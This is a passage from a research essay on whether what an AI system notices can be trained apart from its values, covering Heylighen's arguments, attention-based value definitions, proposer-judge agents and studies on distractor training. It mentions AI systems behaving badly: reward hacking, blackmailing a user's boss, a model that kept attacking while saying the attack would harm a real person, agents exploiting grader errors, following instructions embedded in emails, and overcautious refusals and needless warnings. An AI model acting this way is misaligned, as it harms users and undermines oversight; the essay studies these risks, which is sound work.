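6. Knowledge and values can't be separated in a language model, so the orthogonality thesis fails for it.

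Heylighen applies this to the paperclip story. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would think about machinery and materials. Even if it discovered a way to make paperclips from living tissue, he says, the probability that it would suggest using people is zero, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

The first two steps are sound, but the third uses "value" very broadly. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, or criteria for rating some options above others. A chess program that discards bad moves has values by that definition, though they have no ethical content. The frame problem shows that an intelligent agent needs a filter suited to its goal, but an agent with a terrible goal could have an excellent filter, such as a burglar who is good at noticing unlocked windows. Step 4 therefore doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim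 about what is possible. Step 5 could still be true, since it is about how developers happen to build language models.

Heylighen has a related argument against the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would try to remove every obstacle to it. A system that makes paperclips could never finish listing the obstacles, which would include termites, sunspots, rust and burrowing rodents. This is true, but an agent doesn't need a complete list to remove an obstacle it faces.

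### From improbable text to safe behaviour

Suppose Heylighen is right that harmful continuations are very improbable. It still doesn't follow that a model will behave safely.

Small probabilities add up over a long task. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful step each time it acts, and it acts 1,000 times, the chance of at least one harmful step is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the chance is one in a million per step, the chance for the whole task falls to about 0.1%, but about a thousand out of a million such tasks would still include a harmful step.

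The probabilities also depend on the preceding text. Heylighen thinks the training text is very unlikely to include criminal plans, but people write many crime novels, war histories and court reports. A murder is a plausible continuation of a story that has been heading towards one. After an agent has worked for hours, much of the text it is continuing is its own record of that work, which may not resemble anything a human wrote.

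Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring steps more probable, including some that are rare in human text. Heylighen accepts that reward hacking, in which a system exploits loopholes in its score, is a real problem. He also accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He expects guardrails to prevent the obvious cases but says people might get around them.

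His main example is a model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is", almost certainly with something like "morally wrong". This shows what the model says, which doesn't always match what it does. In replays of the UK AI Security Institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 usually answered that its attack would harm a real person, and it kept attacking.

The most serious difficulty for salience is that when a model overlooks something, it usually still produces ordinary text. An assistant could very plausibly write "I've booked a table for eight on Thursday" whether or not someone at the table is allergic to the sauces, so a filter that removes bizarre and wicked continuations won't remove this one. Heylighen points out that people can retrain a model that systematically makes a certain mistake, but somebody has to discover the mistake first.

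Part of his argument still holds. In pretraining, a model learns from human text both what people care about and when they tend to bring it up, so its values and its sense of what is salient come largely from the same source. This counts against the second condition.

### Values as policies of attention

Heylighen thinks that values direct attention. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, go further and define a value as a pattern of attention. (They use "alignment target" in a different sense, for a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective.) Their definition has three parts:

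- An attentional policy is a criterion that a person pays attention to when making a choice.
- The policy is "constitutive" if it isn't merely a means to an end, because the person considers attending to it part of living well.
- A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in a certain kind of choice.

Suppose you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a close friend. You might check whether it is open and whether it is intimate enough for the conversation you want to have. Of these two criteria, only intimacy is part of a value.

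The definition makes vague words more precise. "Honesty", for example, covers several values. One person pays attention to the limits of their evidence, another to how a listener might misunderstand them, and a third to the feeling that their words don't match what they think.

Klingefjord and colleagues collected values of this kind by having a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI model should answer three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. The chatbot turned each person's answers into a short list of things to attend to. Participants then judged which of two lists was wiser in a given context, and the researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph". Most participants (89.1%) felt that the process represented them well. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adopts the same definition as one example of a "thick" model of value.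 It adds that the method filters out ideological slogans and finds the criteria people use when they choose.

If values are policies of attention, an assistant that never considers what its guests can eat doesn't value their health, even if it says it does. People often judge each other this way. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday every year will struggle to convince the friend that it was only an oversight.

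But the definition leaves out most of what an assistant has to notice. Whether a sauce contains nuts is an instrumental matter, like whether the restaurant is open. An assistant could have a firm policy of attending to anything that might harm a guest and still not recognise that macarons might harm one. The interviews also record what people say they attend to, which may differ from what they actually attend to. And Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for later work, so their study can't show whether a model trained on these lists would notice more.

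This position is closer to the case for a separate target than it first appears. Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish values from goals and describe goals as strategies for pursuing a value. Developers who followed them would specify both what a model should attend to and what it should achieve.

### What a moral principle needs before anyone can apply it

Philosophers have argued about a similar question for decades. Under Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. To apply this test, a person must describe the proposed action, and Elizabeth Anscombe objected that every action has many true descriptions. In an example that Vaccarino Bremner retells, a man pumps poisoned water into a house full of Nazis. He is moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants. "Moving my arm"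 passes Kant's test and "poisoning the inhabitants" doesn't, but he can't use the test to choose between these descriptions.

Jonathan Dancy has shown that one more fact can change which description of an act is relevant. Causing someone pain is wrong. If the pain is a legal punishment for a recognised offence, causing it may not be wrong. If the court convicted an innocent person, it is wrong again. Someone who knows all the right principles but misses the fact that the person is innocent will reach the wrong answer.

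Barbara Herman's solution is that people also need "rules of moral salience", which pick out the features that a description of an action must include, such as that it involves a lie. The rules are "not themselves moral rules", and people learn them through upbringing and moral training. On her account, a principle and the ability to notice when it applies have different sources, much as the second condition requires. The same gap could affect an AI system whose developers give it written principles. A principle against endangering people won't help if nothing in the system connects the booking with danger.

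Tsu doubts that rules could fill this gap. Almost anything can matter morally in the right circumstances, even doing something on a Tuesday, if a close friend's funeral is that day. A finite list of rules will omit some of these cases, and a person who checked for every possible exception would face the frame problem. This is a good objection to the rules but not to separation, because Tsu's own shoelace example assumes that someone can be committed to a principle and fail to notice that it applies.

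Other work in this tradition does count against separation. *Rethinking our Maxims* traces people's principles of action to the way their upbringing shapes their emotions and desires. If children learn both what to want and what to notice from the same upbringing, people meet the second condition only in part.

### Prejudice without false beliefs

In *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience*, the philosopher Jessie Munton argues that a prejudice can consist entirely in how easily different pieces of information come to mind, even if all the information is true. Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* gives the example of Mary, whom the word "Muslim" reminds of terrorist attacks she saw on the news. She has plenty of other accurate beliefs about Muslims, but they don't come to mind as readily.

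A language model could have the same fault and still pass every test of factual accuracy, so correcting its facts wouldn't help. This supports the third condition, at least where the alternative remedy is better information.

It is less clear that Munton's examples separate noticing from wanting. In one, Esther's parents know her faults as well as her strengths, but the strengths come to mind first. Munton treats this as part of loving her. In another, a committed feminist finds herself noticing details of other women's appearance although she believes they are irrelevant. Her attention does seem to conflict with what she cares about.

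In *The Ethics of Attention*, Watzl asks what standards apply to attention in general. Some concern whether it serves a person's goals. Suppose someone reading CVs dwells on the strengths of applicants from their own group and the weaknesses of everyone else. If they want to hire the best person, that goal is enough to explain why this is a mistake. But Watzl suggests the pattern may also be irrational in itself, because it rests on a prejudice that the evidence doesn't support.

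If some standards of attention aren't instrumental, an agent could achieve its goal perfectly and still attend badly. Watzl discusses an example from Lawrence Blum in which John and Joan are on the subway with a woman carrying a heavy shopping bag. They both see her, but her discomfort stands out to Joan but not to John. Blum thinks that if John is generally like this, he has a character flaw that goes beyond how he will act.

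This may be the right way to judge a person, but it matters less for an assistant that books dinners, since almost all the harm from poor attention comes through what the assistant does or fails to do. Seana Shiffrin's account of negligence, which Watzl also describes, is more useful here. She thinks people have a duty to attend to how their permissible aims affect their other responsibilities. An assistant with a narrow goal would need a similar duty, because its goal may leave out the people the assistant could harm.

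### A plan that never comes up

Watzl quotes a review of self-control research according to which attention determines "which options enter the choice set". Two AI safety researchers, Steven Byrnes and Alex Turner, have written about agents that work roughly like this. In Byrnes's model of the brain, one part generates thoughts, including plans, and other parts assess them. A thought that scores well can lead to action, and one that scores badly gives way to another. Turner has examined AI agent designs in which an "actor" searches for plans and a "grader" scores them.

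These designs suggest a simple argument for separation: a judge can't choose a plan that never comes up. Say the best plan is to phone the restaurant and ask for dishes without nuts, and each plan that the proposer generates has a probability *q* of being this one. The chance that it never comes up in *n* attempts is

(1 − q)^n

If *q* is 0.01 and the assistant considers 50 plans, it misses the best one about 60% of the time, however good its judge is. It would have to consider 299 plans to miss the best one less than 5% of the time. If a better proposer raised *q* to 0.2, 14 plans would be enough.

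The judge also depends on how the proposer describes each plan. "Book the popular place on the corner" and "serve ground nuts to someone with a severe allergy" may describe the same plan, as in Anscombe's example of the pump. A judge that sees only the first description has no reason to reject the plan.

One objection is that the judge trains the proposer. In Byrnes's model, as in reinforcement learning generally, thoughts that score well become more likely to come up again. Over time the proposer should absorb the judge's values, and the separation should shrink. This is probably true of plans that come up fairly often. But the judge can't reinforce a plan that has never come up, and it can't compare an acceptable plan with a much better one that it has never scored.

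Turner's work suggests a risk in the obvious remedy of proposing more plans. He argues that an agent searching for whatever its grader scores highest will tend to find the grader's mistakes. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but the grader mistakenly gives it the top score. An agent that proposes 50 plans has about a 0.5% chance of coming across such a plan, while one that proposes 50,000 has a more than 99% chance. Some of an agent's safety may therefore come from never thinking of such plans. Turner would prefer an agent's values to influence which plans it looks for, so that an agent that cares about its guests doesn't look for plans that only seem safe.

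Salience and values would be much harder to separate in an agent like that, so the answer depends partly on how engineers build the system. An agent with a distinct proposer and judge meets the first condition almost automatically. A language model has no such division, because the same weights suggest and evaluate plans, although some systems generate several answers and then choose between them.

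### Different meanings of "goal"

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Everyone could agree that an assistant overlooked an allergy and would have booked the grill if reminded. Supporters of the capability objection would say it had the right goal but lacked a skill. Heylighen counts every criterion that steers an agent's selection as a value, so he could say its values were slightly wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues could say it had the right goal but lacked a value, or had the value and failed to apply it.

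If an agent's goal covers only the options and outcomes it considers, the assistant's goal was sound. But defining the goal this narrowly makes the first condition fairly easy to meet, so meeting it proves less than it might seem to.

The disagreement is about what would eliminate such oversights. Suppose developers gave three copies of an assistant different extra training, then counted how often each found an allergy that the request didn't mention.

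| Extra training | Who would expect it to help a lot |
|---|---|
| Harder problems in mathematics and coding | People who think noticing is part of general ability |
| Requests that state an allergy, with a reward for taking it seriously | People who think noticing and valuing are inseparable |
| Requests that leave the allergy in the calendar, with a penalty for missing it | People who think salience is separate |

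The third kind of training would very likely help whichever view is right, because it closely resembles the test, so the first two results would be more informative. If either of the first two kinds of training removed most of the oversights, developers would have little reason to treat salience as a separate target, at least for allergies. An even better test would involve something that none of the training covered, such as a guest who uses a wheelchair or one who has recently given up drinking.

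## Can what a system notices be trained or corrected directly?

Researchers have tried to change what AI systems notice while leaving the task the same, though nobody seems to have compared three copies of an assistant in exactly this way. Several of their methods work fairly well against the kind of distraction they target, but the gains tend to shrink in new conditions. Few of the studies checked whether the training also changed the system's goal.

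Most of this work deals with systems that give too much weight to irrelevant features. It is harder to make a system notice something it would otherwise overlook, because somebody usually has to know in advance what it would miss.

### Penalties for using the wrong features

A model trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned that asthma made readmission to hospital less likely. Patients with asthma were really in more danger, but they had received better care. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, retell this case and propose penalising a network for relying on features that someone has marked as irrelevant. Apart from a standard term that keeps the weights small, their loss is

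loss = error in the answers + λ × Σ (A_i × slope_i)²

where A_i is 1 if someone has marked feature *i* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, slope_i is how quickly the network's output changes as that feature changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They tested this on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. During training, the shade of the square matched the digit, but in the test it was random. Without the penalty, the network got 55% of the test digits right, compared with 96% for the same kind of network on ordinary digits. The penalty raised its accuracy to that level.

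However, the slope can be zero even when the output depends on a feature. Suppose a network's output jumps when the brightness of the square passes 0.5. The slope is zero at brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.8, so there is no penalty at either, although the square determines the network's answer. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) showed that slope penalties need heavy smoothing of the network to work well, and smoothing can also weaken its use of relevant features.

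Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, instead vary the irrelevant features around each training example and penalise the steepest slope they find. One test used pictures of skin lesions, where networks can learn to rely on bandages.

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.0% | 51.7% |
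| The 2017 penalty | 72.5% | 63.0% |
| The best version of the new penalty | 87.3% | 78.2% |

The older penalty made the network less sensitive to everything, including the lesions. The newer one avoided this, and on some datasets it worked with only a fifth of the training examples marked. But someone still had to mark what was irrelevant, which is much easier for a bandage than for an entry in a calendar.

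### When only the explanation improves

These penalties act on a map of which parts of the picture seem to affect the network's answer. A network could learn to produce a better map without changing what it relies on.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested for this by having networks name items of clothing shown on photographic backgrounds. In up to 95% of the training pictures, a shortcut also indicated the answer. Depending on the version, the shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. In the main test, the shortcuts were random.

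The researchers compared two kinds of training. One kind penalised maps that extended beyond the clothing or didn't match its outline. The other changed the pictures, and worked best when the network also trained on copies that showed only the clothing.

The penalties raised the share of the map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It also made the networks better at recognising clothing without the shortcut, especially when the shortcut was a square or a background rather than a tint, which covers the clothing too.

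This is good evidence that training on a visible sign of attention can improve the sign much more than the behaviour. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues had already found no strong link between corrected maps and performance in new conditions in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019). By contrast, in one of Dembinsky and colleagues' tests, the network became more accurate and relied more on the clothing, while all six kinds of map became less faithful to what affected its answers.

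A language model's written reasoning is also a visible sign of what it notices. If developers rewarded the dinner assistant for writing "I have checked for allergies", it might learn to write the sentence without opening the calendar. Rewarding it for finding a note that the request doesn't mention would be safer, because writing the sentence alone wouldn't be rewarded.

The same concern applies to training attention weights directly. *CAT* (2025) describes training a language model to give more weight to words with a causal role than to other words. But attention weights are only part of a model's salience function, so better weights don't guarantee that the model will use the information better.

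### Practice with distractors

A more direct approach is to train a model on problems that contain irrelevant material and reward only the right answer. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic problems about how many shops there are in different places. They could add as many irrelevant shops as they liked without changing the solution.

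They trained copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps, then tested them on problems with up to 22. The table shows how often every step of the solution was correct.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, without | 16 to 22 steps, with distractors | 16 to 22 steps, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 82.0% | 13.2% | 17.1% |
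| Few | 64.8% | 67.3% | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| Many | 78.0% | 82.3% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems of familiar length that contained distractors, and it did not lower accuracy on those without. The model did poorly on longer problems with distractors, but it did almost as poorly on long problems without them, so its resistance to distraction seems to have carried over. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the distractors were of the same kind as in training and the longer problems had less room for them.

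Training with a few distractors made the model worse at long problems than training with no distractors. It is less clear why this happened.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, ran a harder test. They trained models on one collection of questions and distractors, then tested them on 11 benchmarks from other sources, covering document search, reasoning, alignment and the use of tools. The most difficult distractors were passages that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. These are the average scores (harmonic means) of a small model, Qwen3-4B, with such distractors present:

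| Treatment | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| A prompt designed to help it find relevant text | 25.0 |
| Training it to imitate good answers | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers | 31.5 |
| The same, with an extra reward for finding the relevant text | 33.4 |

Imitation made the model worse, and Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model forgetting other abilities. Reinforcement learning helped, but a model can also earn a reward for right answers by ignoring the text and answering from memory. To earn the extra reward, the model had to quote or paraphrase the useful passage, and a second model checked what it wrote against the correct passage.

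The extra reward raised the scores for final answers as well as the number of good quotations, so the model was learning more than how to quote well. The gains were smaller for a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose score rose from 41.6 to 44.4. This method also needs someone to identify the useful passage in advance. Developers could do this for allergies in a calendar, but not for a danger they hadn't thought of.

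With the same distractors present, Qwen3-4B's score on a set of questions about survival instinct rose from 59.7 to 76.3 after training. The training may have changed the model's goals, or it may only have stopped the distractors from interfering with its answers. Comparing its scores before and after training with no distractors present would help to settle this.

Some distractors are instructions. For example, an assistant summarising an email that tells its reader to reply by noon might treat this as an order to itself. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that larger models were often more easily distracted in such tests than smaller ones. Reinforcement learning improved resistance by up to 15.5% without making the models worse at following instructions in general. This suggests that the training was fairly specific, but it doesn't rule out a change in the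 models' goals, because a model can follow instructions just as well after its goals have changed.

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) uses a similar idea. Each training example contains up to three decoy instructions, and a separate block specifies which instruction to carry out. The decoys don't change the correct output, so a model that responds to an instruction's position or commanding tone gets a higher loss.

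### Filtering the context

Developers can also change a model's input instead of its weights, which should leave its goal unchanged. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, had a language model rewrite its input without the irrelevant parts, then answer from the new version. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), this worked better than answering from the original input on factual questions, maths problems and longer pieces of writing when that input contained opinions or irrelevant details.

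The main problem is that the filter itself has to judge what is relevant. If a user asks for macarons, a filter that doesn't connect them with nuts will remove the allergy note, and the model can't recover it. R3CON reduces this risk by going back to the original documents, but takes much more computation.

Lee and colleagues tried three methods that refine prompts or organise the context, and none made models noticeably more resistant to distractors. The methods removed only some of the irrelevant text and sometimes discarded information the task required. They also relied on language models, which the same distractors could mislead.

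*Learning to Focus* (2025) uses filtering during training instead. It compares a small model with a stronger one to identify distracting words, then trains the small model on versions of the problems with those words removed. This improved the small model's mathematics and coding. But if the stronger model wrongly treats a word as a distraction, the small model could learn to ignore it too.

### Reminders, rules and constitutions

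The easiest way to make something salient is to mention it. Adding "check the calendar for allergies" to the assistant's instructions would probably have prevented the bad booking. General advice seems less reliable, since Lee and colleagues' prompt produced only a tiny gain.

A longer list needs a procedure for applying it. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) tests one called ALIGN3. The model reasons about how to be helpful, applies the safety rules near the end of its reasoning, and then checks its plan against every rule before it answers. This reduced safety violations with little extra text, but the rules have to be in the model's input.

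In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company described training models to recall its safety rules and reason about them before answering. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains the first stage:

1. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant rules, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. Developers train a model to produce that reasoning and answer from the request alone, so it has to recall the rules for itself.

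In OpenAI's version, the same model could fill both roles, which means it could already give a suitable answer when the rules were in view. Much of what it learned at this stage was probably to recall the rules, which is a change in salience. But it also practised obeying them, and OpenAI followed this stage with reinforcement learning, so the method may well have changed the model's goals too.

Later work raises doubts about how much the recalled rules matter. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which training on simple reasoning made models about as safe as training with the rules did. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from thinking about safety at all.

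*STAR-1* (2025), a successor to OpenAI's method, sorts requests into eight categories and has a written policy for each. A request for a deceptive email to steal someone's bank details falls under privacy. A request to book a team dinner would probably fit none of the categories, so no policy would apply, even though the booking could put someone in hospital.

Developers also publish broader documents, sometimes called constitutions, about how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its "formal framework for model behavior". Guo and Wolfe (2026), who introduced a set of tests for the Model Spec, say it covers conflicting instructions, risky situations, sensitive topics, and defaults for things like honesty and style. They say it changes as OpenAI finds "new cases that require specification".

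Like Herman's rules of moral salience, such a document can't list everything that might matter. A specific consideration, such as checking for allergies, is easy to apply but doesn't help with a guest who uses a wheelchair. If the consideration is broad, the assistant still has to notice when it applies. Tests based on the document will tend to have the same gaps, so a high score on them is weak evidence about cases its writers didn't foresee.

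### Too much vigilance

If developers respond by making a system look out for everything, it may also give many more needless warnings. Suppose 10 of 1,000 bookings involve a dangerous allergy. One assistant warns about 9 of the 10 and gives needless warnings for 2% of the other bookings, for a total of about 29 warnings. A more vigilant assistant catches all 10 but gives needless warnings for 20% of the other bookings, for a total of about 208.

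If users read every warning, the vigilant assistant protects one more guest. But if they tire of the warnings and read only half, it protects about five guests instead of nine. If the assistant refuses to book whenever it sees a possible danger, 198 groups also miss a dinner that would have been safe.

Vigilance can also use up effort that a model needs for the task. Lee and colleagues found that models reasoned for longer and were less accurate when distractors closely resembled the question. The researchers think the models were checking whether the extra text mattered. Training with irrelevant material can counteract this wasted effort if some of the material looks important, such as an allergy note about a guest who isn't coming.

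### Steering a system through what it notices

Anyone who can correct what a system notices can also misuse that control. In Lee and colleagues' tests, adding irrelevant passages that resembled the questions lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on a test of social bias from 94.0% to 60.5%, with no change to the model. Some of the drop may have been confusion, but it shows how much the surrounding text can change a model's answers.

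Someone could deliberately change an assistant's choices by changing what it notices. Suppose an assistant prefers a safe grill to every other restaurant and books the grill whenever it notices it. If a booking website moves the grill to a later page and the chance that the assistant notices it falls from 90% to 30%, the grill loses two thirds of the assistant's bookings, although the assistant's preferences haven't changed.

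A test of the assistant's goals would find nothing wrong, because the assistant would still choose the grill whenever it saw both restaurants. To detect the manipulation, an auditor would have to compare the assistant's bookings with those it makes when given the full list of restaurants, and the website may be the only party that has that list.
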